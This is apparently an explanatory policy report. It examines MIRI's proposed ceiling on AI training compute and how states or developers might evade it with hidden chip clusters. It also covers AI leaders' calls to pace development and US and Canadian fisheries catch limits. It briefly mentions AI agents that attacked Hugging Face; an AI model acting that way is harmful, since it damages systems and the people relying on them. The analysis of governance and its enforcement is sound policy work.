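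MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure them only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how developers train it, which would be far more invasive.

Improving algorithms are another reason to set the ceiling low. MIRI expects an agreement to take effect one to two years after its proposal. If efficiency triples every year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would by then be as capable as one that took 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of the proposal. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The ceiling might therefore permit new models as capable as some that were above it when it was proposed.

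These arguments support a low ceiling but not 10^24 in particular. Developers have trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP without producing superintelligence, which is fairly good evidence that 10^24 is safe with the same methods, but it is also evidence that 10^25 is safe. The lower figure adds a tenfold safety buffer, which would last about two years if efficiency tripled annually. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study, and they do not estimate what society would lose by choosing 10^24 instead of 10^25.

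The proposal cites arms control as a precedent for limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But governments owned those ships and had a good idea of what the ships could do, whereas private companies make most frontier models, and people disagree about how dangerous the models are.

The decision to leave existing models in use has become harder to defend since 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted AI development to stop before anyone built a system that could automate much of AI research, because it could find more efficient algorithms that offset limits on hardware. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research, a judgment based partly on models it expected to build. If AI can already speed up research that much, then by Scher and colleagues' reasoning,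 limits on training may no longer be enough.

### Sixteen chips for 730 days

Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that a group of this size would need 730 days to reach the ceiling. The draft counts one H100 as 989 trillion operations per second, so the calculation is:

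16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

This assumes that the chips run at their full theoretical speed for two years. At 40 per cent of that speed, the share Clark assumed in his cost estimates, they would need about five years. Evading the ceiling with a small group of chips is therefore harder than MIRI's example suggests. However, the figure of 989 trillion applies to 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which developers can also use for training, so the time would fall to about two and a half years.

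A larger hidden cluster is a more serious threat. About 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their full 16-bit speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. They would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices, which many governments and companies could afford. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but a cluster of that size could reach the ceiling in three days.

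The parties would rely on national authorities to find smaller clusters. These authorities could check sales records, interview technicians and require owners to report their chips. This could work well in a country that wants to comply. If a government were hiding its own project, the other parties would have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

MIRI acknowledges that the limit of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. It also says a higher ceiling would be easier to enforce, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. A lower ceiling provides a larger safety buffer if everyone obeys it, but makes cheating cheaper and harder to detect.

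### Better algorithms, refusal and lost benefits

Improving algorithms would eventually defeat any fixed ceiling. If efficiency tripled every year, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips to prevent the same capability. After three years the limit would fall from 16 H100s to

16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6,

which is less than a single chip. Scher and colleagues fear that governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider undesirable even if it is possible.

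The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, so the parties could check compliance partly by interviewing them. But a discovery can come without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold. Researchers can also hide an idea much more easily than a data centre.

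One reader of MIRI's explanation on the online forum LessWrong thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about 28 hours at full speed, and the reader argued that no plan should depend on preventing computations that small. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement could fail if a new approach needed much less compute. In that case, a ceiling of 10^24 would provide little protection, and the outcome would depend on the research restrictions.

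States might also refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Scher and colleagues propose offering participants security and access to AI infrastructure, and using export controls and sanctions against states that refuse. If these measures failed, coalition members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist. They expect leaders who understand the danger to act, but offer little evidence that leaders will come to share their view.

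The most obvious objection is that society would forgo the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the loss. They take the figure from expert opinion. In one survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task, and most put it lower. Even if 10 per cent is right, the case for the agreement depends on how much of that risk it would remove.

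Governments could also misuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, ten people or fewer might end up with control of it. They would limit governments' new powers by defining them narrowly and sharing control among several countries.

### Higher caps and tradable permits

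Scher and colleagues cite Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) as another plan to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of technology. The limits he gives as an example are much higher, at 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one.

About 100,000 H100s at full theoretical speed perform 10^20 operations per second, so they would take 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. On Clark's assumptions, a run of that size costs about $1 billion. Only two models are forecast to exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, so Aguirre's cap at that level would at first affect only the largest runs. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 is a thousand times lower, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025.

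Aguirre's second limit, 10^20 FLOP per second, applies to the compute used to run a model, which MIRI's training ceiling does not cover. This limit is also generous. Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly 810 billion operations per token, so at that rate it could produce about 120 million tokens per second.

A government could limit the total compute used for training, rather than the compute used for each model, and let developers trade permits, as some governments do for carbon emissions. If it issued permits for 10^26 FLOP a year and divided them equally among ten developers, each could train a model with 10^25 FLOP, or one could buy all the permits and train a single model with 10^26. Permits would go to the developers willing to pay the most for them. Regulators could also see from the price how much developers valued a higher limit, which they otherwise have to infer from lobbying.

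However, a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while 10^26 operations are probably more dangerous in one model than spread over ten. The government would therefore still need a ceiling for each model. Permits would also reward developers for getting more capability from each operation. Emissions trading is meant to encourage such efficiency gains, but in AI these gains would undermine the limit.

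### What developers have endorsed

AI developers have called for slower progress but not for a ceiling like MIRI's. In July 2026, after the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI researchers were among the signers of "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for coordination on the speed of development. One of them, Leo Gao, compared an explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival required a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

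Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among democratic countries, and then seeking wider international agreement. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

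Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI's proposal would also let researchers study existing models. Both sides agree that this work is useful, but they disagree about how long it will take and whether companies can safely build more capable models in the meantime.

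Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators too. According to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), he said progress should be slower than it could be but not stop, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed a deliberate pace. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the essay.

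Some critics see a commercial motive. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, argues that most business customers do not need the newest models. Leading developers could therefore save billions of dollars on training and sell their existing models while new regulation burdened their cheaper rivals.

MIRI's ceiling would protect the leading developers from new competitors even more. They could keep selling models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, and no newcomer could train one. They have not asked for such a ceiling, which suggests they expect to gain more from building better models, though they may also doubt that other countries would comply.

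MIRI and Amodei also differ on China's role. MIRI wants China to govern the agreement jointly with the United States, whereas Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would also seek China's cooperation on safety, but China has less reason to cooperate with a plan meant to preserve an American lead.

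### Developments up to December 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined principles for a law but again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, public agencies or licensed outsiders could block the training or release of a model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. These rules could stop a particular model but would let developers continue once they met the safety requirements.

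The plan would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. About 134 days passed between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. Added in full to a cycle of that length, a 14-day wait would extend it by about 10 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 45 to 67 per cent. The real delay would probably be smaller, because staff could continue the work with older models.

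Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January. During the delay, it moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This somewhat supports Amodei's claim that developers can use extra time well, although the count does not show how serious the issues were.

Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limiting American compute would probably shrink the United States' lead but not eliminate it. That supports a modest slowdown by the United States alone, but a lead of about a year would run out during a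 halt lasting decades. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part, which would clarify whether he objects to any such pause or only to a unilateral one.

OpenAI's proposal of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, was closer to a ceiling because it would limit how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. The proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity, the proposed measure, is difficult to compare between companies.

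Some American politicians want to go further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), violators could face up to 20 years in prison, but the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

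The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A developer cannot safely test for that capability and may not know before training whether a model will meet the definition. MIRI's draft uses a similar definition but avoids this problem by presuming that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

MIRI's proposal needs the United States and China, and neither government has shown interest in a ceiling. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. The two countries have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting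 AI incidents, a much smaller commitment than letting each other's inspectors approve training runs. In early December, Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197* described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, and no government appeared to have adopted a ceiling on training compute.

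## American fisheries law: catch limits bound by scientific advice

American law limits the annual catch from federally managed fish stocks. Regional councils, whose members include fishermen, set each stock's limit, but since 2006 the law has forbidden them to exceed the level their scientists recommend. In the latest official report, fishing was too heavy on 15 of 522 stocks, the fewest on record. For about half of the 522, however, the government does not know whether the stock has become too small.

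### Growth, effort and catch

The usual explanation of why a fishery needs a limit comes from a model that the economist Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer developed independently in 1954. A small stock grows slowly because few fish are breeding. A very large one also grows slowly, because the fish are crowded and short of food. Growth is fastest in between, as in this formula from QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, an online economics lecture:

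growth per year = r × stock × (1 − stock ÷ K)

Here r is the growth rate of a very small stock, and K is the largest stock the habitat can support. The catch depends on how many fish there are and how hard people fish:

catch per year = q × effort × stock

Effort could be measured in days at sea, for example, and q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. The stock stops changing when the catch equals the growth. Setting the two formulas equal and solving for the stock gives

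stock = K × (1 − q × effort ÷ r).

Suppose r is 0.4, K is 100,000 tonnes and q is 0.0001. With 2,000 units of effort, the stock settles at 50,000 tonnes, half of K, where growth is fastest. The yearly catch is then

0.0001 × 2,000 × 50,000 = 10,000 tonnes.

The maximum sustainable yield is the largest catch people can take year after year without shrinking the stock further. More fishing would catch more fish at first but fewer in the long run.

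Now suppose that fish sell for $1,000 a tonne and each unit of effort costs $2,000. Revenue works out at 10,000 × effort − 2.5 × effort², so

profit = 8,000 × effort − 2.5 × effort².

Profit is highest at 1,600 units of effort and falls to zero at 3,200.

| | Highest profit | Maximum sustainable yield | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (units) | 1,600 | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Stock (tonnes) | 60,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
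| Catch per year (tonnes) | 9,600 | 10,000 | 6,400 |
| Revenue | $9.6 million | $10 million | $6.4 million |
| Cost | $3.2 million | $4 million | $6.4 million |
| Profit | $6.4 million | $6 million | 0 |

A company that owned the whole fishery would choose 1,600 units. It would catch 400 tonnes less than the maximum sustainable yield, giving up $400,000 worth of fish but saving $800,000 in costs.

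Under open access, anyone may enter the fishery, so no one gains by leaving fish in the sea. At 2,000 units of effort, each unit catches five tonnes, worth $5,000, and a newcomer expects to earn $3,000 after costs. But the total catch is already at its long-run maximum, so the newcomer's five tonnes come out of what the other boats would have caught. People keep entering until a unit of effort catches only two tonnes, which just covers its cost. The fleet then uses twice as much effort as the sole owner's would, catches a third less and makes no profit.

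How much the sole owner holds back depends on how they weigh future income against money now. At the maximum sustainable yield, catching one more tonne brings in $600 after costs. Leaving it in the sea would make the other fish slightly easier to catch, saving about $80 a year, a return of roughly 13 per cent. An owner who could earn more than that elsewhere, or who had to repay a loan at a higher rate, would fish beyond the maximum sustainable yield even without competitors.

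Open-access fisheries do not always follow the model. Webster, in *Beyond the Tragedy in Global Fisheries*, points to lobster fishers who came to share a conservation ethic and keep to rules they see as beneficial. Other departures from the model make overfishing worse. Fish that gather in schools can remain easy to catch even when few are left, and better equipment reduces the cost of finding them. If the cost of effort in the example fell from $2,000 to $1,000, the open-access fleet would grow to 3,600 units, the stock would shrink to 10,000 tonnes, and the catch would fall to 3,600 tonnes. The fleet would still make no profit.

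### Why a quota at the maximum is risky

Suppose a manager tries to solve the problem by fixing the catch at 10,000 tonnes a year, and a few bad breeding seasons then reduce the stock from 50,000 to 40,000 tonnes. The stock now grows by only 9,600 tonnes a year, so a catch of 10,000 tonnes shrinks it further. Growth slows again, and the stock eventually collapses unless the manager lowers the quota or breeding improves. If the manager instead holds effort at 2,000 units, the catch falls to 8,000 tonnes and the stock recovers.

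QuantEcon simulated fisheries under a fixed quota and under constant fishing effort for 100 years, with moderate random variation in growth. Several fisheries with a fixed quota collapsed, while those with constant effort recovered after bad years. Managers have made the same mistake in real fisheries, such as Peru's anchovy fishery, which collapsed in the 1970s under management based on maximum sustainable yield. A catch limit therefore has to change with the size of the stock, and it needs a safety buffer because nobody can count the fish exactly.

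### From the overfishing limit to the catch limit

The Magnuson–Stevens Act of 1976 created eight regional councils to manage fishing in federal waters. The New England council has 18 voting members, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints 12 of them, according to the U.S. Code's *Regional Fishery Management Councils*. Many council members have a stake in the catch, and for decades the councils did not prevent overfishing. Ocean Conservancy's *Drifting Off Course* (2026), an advocacy report, lists cod, red snapper and rockfish among the fish that declined seriously or collapsed.

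In 1996, Congress added requirements to end overfishing and rebuild depleted stocks, and it strengthened them in 2006. The Congressional Research Service's *Ending Overfishing and Rebuilding Fish Stocks in U.S. Federal Waters* explains that annual catch limits were required for all federally managed fisheries by the end of 2011. Councils must also rebuild depleted stocks within ten years, with some exceptions.

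NOAA Fisheries' *Setting an Annual Catch Limit* describes how a council sets the limit. NOAA Fisheries is the federal agency that approves and enforces the councils' plans.

| Step | Who decides | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Overfishing limit | The council | The catch that corresponds to maximum sustainable yield |
| Acceptable biological catch | The council's scientific committee recommends it | A lower figure that allows for scientific uncertainty |
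| Annual catch limit | The council | May equal the scientists' recommendation but not exceed it |
| Annual catch target (optional) | The council | A still lower figure that allows for late or inaccurate catch reports and imperfect control of fishing |

In the example, the overfishing limit for a stock of 50,000 tonnes would be 10,000 tonnes. If the scientists recommended 8,800, the council could set the catch limit at 8,800 or 8,000, but not at 9,000. It then has to choose fishing seasons, gear rules and other measures to keep the catch within the limit, and decide what to do if the catch exceeds it.

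The main difference between the 2006 law and systems in which ministers may set quotas above scientific advice is that the law limits the council's discretion. Councils often set the catch limit at the scientists' recommendation, which suggests that many would set it higher if they could.

### The size of the buffer

One way to calculate the scientists' reduction is to decide how large a chance of overfishing is acceptable. The formula is

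acceptable biological catch = overfishing limit × e^(z × σ).

The symbol σ is the log-error, a measure of how far the estimated overfishing limit tends to be from the true one. A log-error of 0.5 means that the true limit is within a factor of about 1.65 of the estimate roughly two-thirds of the time. The value of z comes from the normal distribution and depends on the accepted chance of overfishing. It is −0.253 for a 40 per cent chance and −0.674 for 25 per cent. With a log-error of 0.5 and an accepted chance of 40 per cent,

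e^(−0.253 × 0.5) ≈ 0.88,

so the catch is 88 per cent of the overfishing limit. Reducing the accepted chance to 25 per cent lowers the catch to 71 per cent of the limit.

| Log-error | 50% chance accepted | 40% chance accepted | 25% chance accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 94% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 78% | 51% |

The result depends on both the scientists' estimate of the error and a policy decision, usually made by the council, about how much risk to accept. A council can therefore influence the recommendation that later binds it, but only by choosing a general rule, which is harder to bend than a single year's quota.

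The formula also gives fishermen a reason to support research. If better surveys reduced the log-error from 1.0 to 0.5, the catch could rise from 78 to 88 per cent of the overfishing limit without increasing the accepted risk.

### Results since the limits took effect

NOAA Fisheries reports on two problems, overfishing and overfished stocks. Overfishing means that people are catching fish too fast to sustain the maximum yield. A stock is overfished if it has become too small to produce that yield. Overfishing can end within a year, but an overfished stock may need decades to recover.

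NOAA Fisheries (2026) released its *Status of Stocks 2025* report at the end of October 2026. Cooke (2026) reports in *Number of stocks on NOAA's overfishing list drops to an all-time low* that the number of stocks subject to overfishing fell from 23 to 15. The agency added no stocks to the list and removed eight, including summer flounder and Gulf of Mexico gag, a type of grouper. The remaining 15 are about 3 per cent of all 522 stocks, or 4 per cent of the number whose overfishing status was known a year earlier.

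The list of stocks subject to overfishing has been shrinking for some time. In its May 2018 report, the agency counted 30 out of 317, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018). By the end of 2023 there were 21, according to National Fisherman's *NOAA’s 2023 Status of Stocks highlights successful management*. The count is more informative than the percentage because the agency keeps adding stocks with a known status. In 2024, for example, it added groups of Caribbean corals and sea urchins that were not subject to overfishing.

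The record on overfished stocks is less clear. The 2018 report listed 35, and the number was 47 at the end of 2023 and 42 a year later. Part of the rise may reflect new assessments. NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* says that pollution, disease and a changing climate can keep a stock small even after fishing falls. It also lists 51 stocks rebuilt since 2000 and 48 still in rebuilding plans.

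In 2024, catches stayed within the limits for about 91 per cent of stocks and exceeded them for roughly 47 stocks. Only 23 stocks were on the overfishing list at the end of that year, so the buffer probably kept many of the excess catches from becoming overfishing, although some of the 47 stocks may have had no known overfishing status.

These figures are fairly good evidence that binding limits reduce overfishing, but they don't show how much of the improvement the 2006 law caused. Two of the eight stocks removed in 2025, Atlantic blue marlin and a Pacific population of silky shark, live in waters that many countries fish. For many stocks, the agency identifies overfishing by comparing the catch with the overfishing limit. If that limit is too high, a stock can shrink without the agency identifying overfishing.

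The recovery of lingcod off the Pacific coast is more direct evidence, because scientists tracked both how heavily the stock was fished and how large it was. Fishing was above the level for maximum sustainable yield for nearly three decades, and by 1993 the stock had fallen to 27 per cent of the size that supports that yield. In 1999 a rebuilding plan sharply reduced the catch, and six years later the government declared the stock rebuilt, ahead of schedule. QuantEcon notes that an unusually large generation of young fish in 1999 helped. The recovery came before the 2006 amendments, so it supports cutting catches in general but not the specific rule that binds councils to scientific advice.

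### The cost of leaving fish in the sea

The immediate objection to a buffer is that fishermen lose income from fish they could have caught safely. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that catch restrictions sometimes harm fishing communities. In the example, reducing fishing effort to 88 per cent of the level that produces the maximum sustainable yield lowers the first year's catch from 10,000 to 8,800 tonnes.

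Most of that loss is temporary. The stock grows from 50,000 to 56,000 tonnes, and the yearly catch recovers to

0.0001 × 1,760 × 56,000 ≈ 9,860 tonnes.

The long-run catch is only 1.4 per cent below the maximum, while costs are 12 per cent lower, so yearly profit rises from $6 million to about $6.3 million. Even with effort at 71 per cent, the fleet would eventually catch about 92 per cent of the maximum and earn more than it did at the maximum catch. A moderate buffer therefore costs a fishery much less than it first seems to. But the loss comes first, and a boat owner with debts may go out of business before the gain arrives.

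This calculation also assumes that the estimate of the overfishing limit is right. If the estimate is far too low, fishermen give up catch every year for little benefit.

### Missing data and overestimated stocks

At the end of 2024, NOAA Fisheries knew the overfishing status of 372 of its 522 stocks, but knew whether a stock was overfished for only 263. The shares with unknown status are smaller among the stocks that fishermen target most, at 13 and 11 per cent.

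When scientists cannot estimate the maximum sustainable yield, a council may leave out the overfishing limit, and the scientific committee may base its recommendation on past catches that seem sustainable. This at least prevents a sudden increase in catches. But catch figures alone cannot show whether a stock is healthy, because a fleet can keep its catch steady by working harder as the stock shrinks.

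An assessment that overestimates a stock is more dangerous than one that is merely uncertain. A catch limit set at 88 per cent of the estimated overfishing limit exceeds the true limit once the estimate is more than about 14 per cent too high. If the true limit is 10,000 tonnes but scientists estimate 13,000, the catch limit would be about 11,450 tonnes, more than the stock can grow in any year. If nobody corrected the mistake, the stock would shrink by about 15 per cent in five years. NOAA Fisheries says several years can pass before a new assessment shows whether a catch limit has ended overfishing.

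*Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (Memarzadeh and Boettiger, 2018) tested a buffer of this kind, with the catch set at 80 per cent of the level for maximum sustainable yield. With a log-error of 0.5, that means accepting about a 33 per cent chance of overfishing. Using simulated and historical catch data, the paper found that this buffer did not reliably prevent collapse when measurements of the stock were moderately inaccurate. A method that accounts for measurement error when planning the whole sequence of future catches avoided overfishing and produced more economic value.

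Their result suggests that a fixed percentage is too simple a response to uncertainty. It is weaker evidence that American limits will fail, because the tested policy kept taking the same share of the estimated stock however small it became, whereas American councils must adopt a rebuilding plan for an overfished stock. These plans typically reduce fishing further.

A commission of Atlantic states, which the federal cap does not bind, sets catch limits for Atlantic menhaden, a small fish that larger fish and birds eat. An assessment update in 2025 substantially reduced earlier estimates of the stock, according to the Forage Fish Campaign's press release *Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission Ignores Mounting Scientific Evidence* (2026). The campaign says the commission's own scientists calculated that a 40 per cent cut was needed for an even chance of meeting its ecological target,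 but in November 2026 the commission cut the 2027 limit by 9 per cent.

The stock is not officially overfished. Shore Daily News' *Menhaden catch decline fuels debate ahead of Chesapeake Bay harvest vote* explains that the target is stricter than the overfishing threshold because it leaves more menhaden for predators. The fleet caught only about 63 per cent of its quota in 2025. Conservationists saw this as a sign of scarce fish, while an industry group blamed rough weather. The commission had already cut the 2026 quota by 20 per cent, and chose that figure partly to avoid the economic effects of a larger cut.

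### Pressure for larger catches in 2025 and 2026

The rule that catch limits follow scientific advice still appears to be in force after the changes of the past two years. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described annual catch limits as the main tool of federal fisheries management. The government's priorities have changed more, with NOAA Fisheries promoting larger harvests in response to President Trump's executive order on seafood competitiveness. In September 2026, the agency announced several dozen priority actions. Its head wrote in *Advancing Agency-Level Reforms to Restore American Seafood Competitiveness* (NOAA Fisheries, 2026) that fishermen wanted the government to clear "bureaucratic barriers". Lotshaw (2026) reports in *NOAA Fisheries Lays Out Priorities For Trump Seafood Order* that one environmental group called the actions a "depraved laundry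 list".

NOAA Fisheries' *Administration Commercial Fishing Industry Wins* says that the administration has opened fisheries faster and raised catch limits based on the best available science. A higher limit can be justified, as when Pacific bluefin tuna recovered a decade ahead of schedule and the American catch allowance for 2025 rose by 80 per cent. Because councils may not exceed the scientists' recommendation, officials who want a larger catch without such a recovery would have to change the stock estimate or the accepted chance of overfishing. Outsiders therefore need to watch those two figures as well as the final limit.

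A sound limit also does little good if the agency enforces it late. Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025) reports that NOAA Fisheries failed to issue the rules needed to close one fishery on time, which left a stock that had been overfished for decades open to unsustainable fishing for nearly a month. Ocean Conservancy also criticised staff dismissals and the delay of the yearly status report, which normally appears in spring. The 2024 edition had not appeared by the end of October 2025, and the next one came out equally late in 2026.

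Webster finds that many fisheries go through a cycle in which depletion creates support for strict rules and recovery weakens it. American fisheries may be entering the recovery stage, since overfishing is at a record low and the government is seeking larger harvests. The 2006 cap makes a return to overfishing harder because a council cannot set a catch limit above the scientific recommendation, even when fish have recovered and pressure to catch more has grown.

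## Atlantic cod and mackerel: quotas set above scientific advice

Canadian and European ministers can set fishing quotas above the level scientists recommend, but American law has barred regional fishery councils from doing so since 2006. Canadian ministers set quotas above the scientific advice for Newfoundland's northern cod in 1989 and 1990, and the government closed the fishery in 1992. Since 2010, countries fishing in the north-east Atlantic have caught on average 39 per cent more mackerel than scientists advised, and by 2025 the stock had fallen below the level scientists consider critical.

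### How scientists overestimated northern cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. The fishery was close to open access until the late 1970s, when Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to 138,500 by 1978, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy*. They recovered to about 230,000 tonnes a year between 1982 and 1987, according to a Fisheries and Oceans Canada stock assessment.

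From 1984 the department aimed for a fairly cautious rate of fishing. To turn that rate into a quota, its scientists had to estimate the size of the stock, which they did partly from the catch and the share of the fish that boats seemed to be taking. Suppose boats landed 240,000 tonnes. If that was 20 per cent of the stock, the stock was 1.2 million tonnes, but if it was 40 per cent, the stock was only 600,000. A quota meant to take 20 per cent would be 240,000 tonnes in the first case and 120,000 in the second.

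The real error was about as large. In 1987 scientists projected that the target rate would allow a catch of 266,000 tonnes in 1988. In early 1989, using new data and a new method, they projected 125,000 tonnes for that year. According to a parliamentary paper published by the Government of Canada, they had underestimated how heavily boats were fishing, which made the stock's growth look better than it was.

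Jake Rice, a former chief scientist of the department, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the first warnings of trouble came in the assessments of 1985 and 1986. Oceans North's *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse, we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019), a commentary from a campaign group, reports that inshore catches fell year after year even though fishermen were working harder. The offshore fleet still had good catch rates, but it was fishing a smaller area further south, so those rates made the stock look healthier than it was.

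### Why ministers set higher quotas

Oceans North's *Will Northern cod's past also be its future* (2019) gives the scientific advice as 125,000 tonnes for both 1989 and 1990. The quotas come from the parliamentary paper, except the 1988 quota, which comes from Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026), a news summary.

| Year | Advised catch (tonnes) | Quota (tonnes) | Quota above advice |
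|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 266,000 | 266,000 | None |
| 1989 | 125,000 | 235,000 | 88% |
| 1990 | 125,000 | 199,262 | 59% |

Ministers were mainly worried about jobs. The quota was still 190,000 tonnes in 1991, and they did not cut it to 120,000 until February 1992. That cut effectively shut the offshore fishery and affected as many as 8,000 jobs. Following the scientific advice in 1989 might have caused similar job losses while the offshore fleet was still catching plenty of fish. The closure of the whole fishery later in 1992 eliminated about 30,000 jobs, according to Goodlede.

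The data were also in dispute. Scientists had just halved their own estimate, so a minister could reasonably wonder whether they would change it again. But not everyone in the industry pressed for larger quotas. A chronology from Memorial University lists a December 1986 review of the government's calculations, sponsored by the Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association. A federal task group followed in 1987, and another federal panel issued an interim report in May 1989. Oceans North says that two expert panels led to recommendations for serious cuts, but that the government ignored most of them.

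### Error, refusal and a changing sea

Scientific error probably accounts for more of the overfishing than ministers' refusal to follow advice. In 1988 the catch matched the advice at 266,000 tonnes. If the right figure was already close to 125,000, following the advice led to about 140,000 tonnes of overfishing that year, and the same error had affected earlier years. The quotas for 1989 and 1990 together exceeded the advice by about 184,000 tonnes. The ministers' refusal is harder to excuse because by then they knew about the error.

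Foreign fleets played a smaller part. In 1986 they took 61,000 tonnes, most of it caught by Spanish and Portuguese boats just outside Canada's limit, but in 1989 their catch put the total only about 5,000 tonnes over the quota.

Environmental change is the third explanation. Unusually cold water in the early 1990s may have killed cod or driven them south. Capelin, the small fish that northern cod mainly eat, has not recovered in more than three decades, according to Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026). A shortage of food would help explain why cod remained scarce so long after most fishing had stopped. Environmental change doesn't justify the quotas of 1989 and 1990, because a slower-growing stock can support less fishing. No one can say whether following the advice would have prevented the collapse, and Oceans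 North notes that few people seem to have studied the question.

### The return of commercial fishing

Some fishing continued under the moratorium, with a quota of 12,350 tonnes in 2019. The government ended the moratorium in 2024 and has since raised the quota from 18,000 tonnes to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026.

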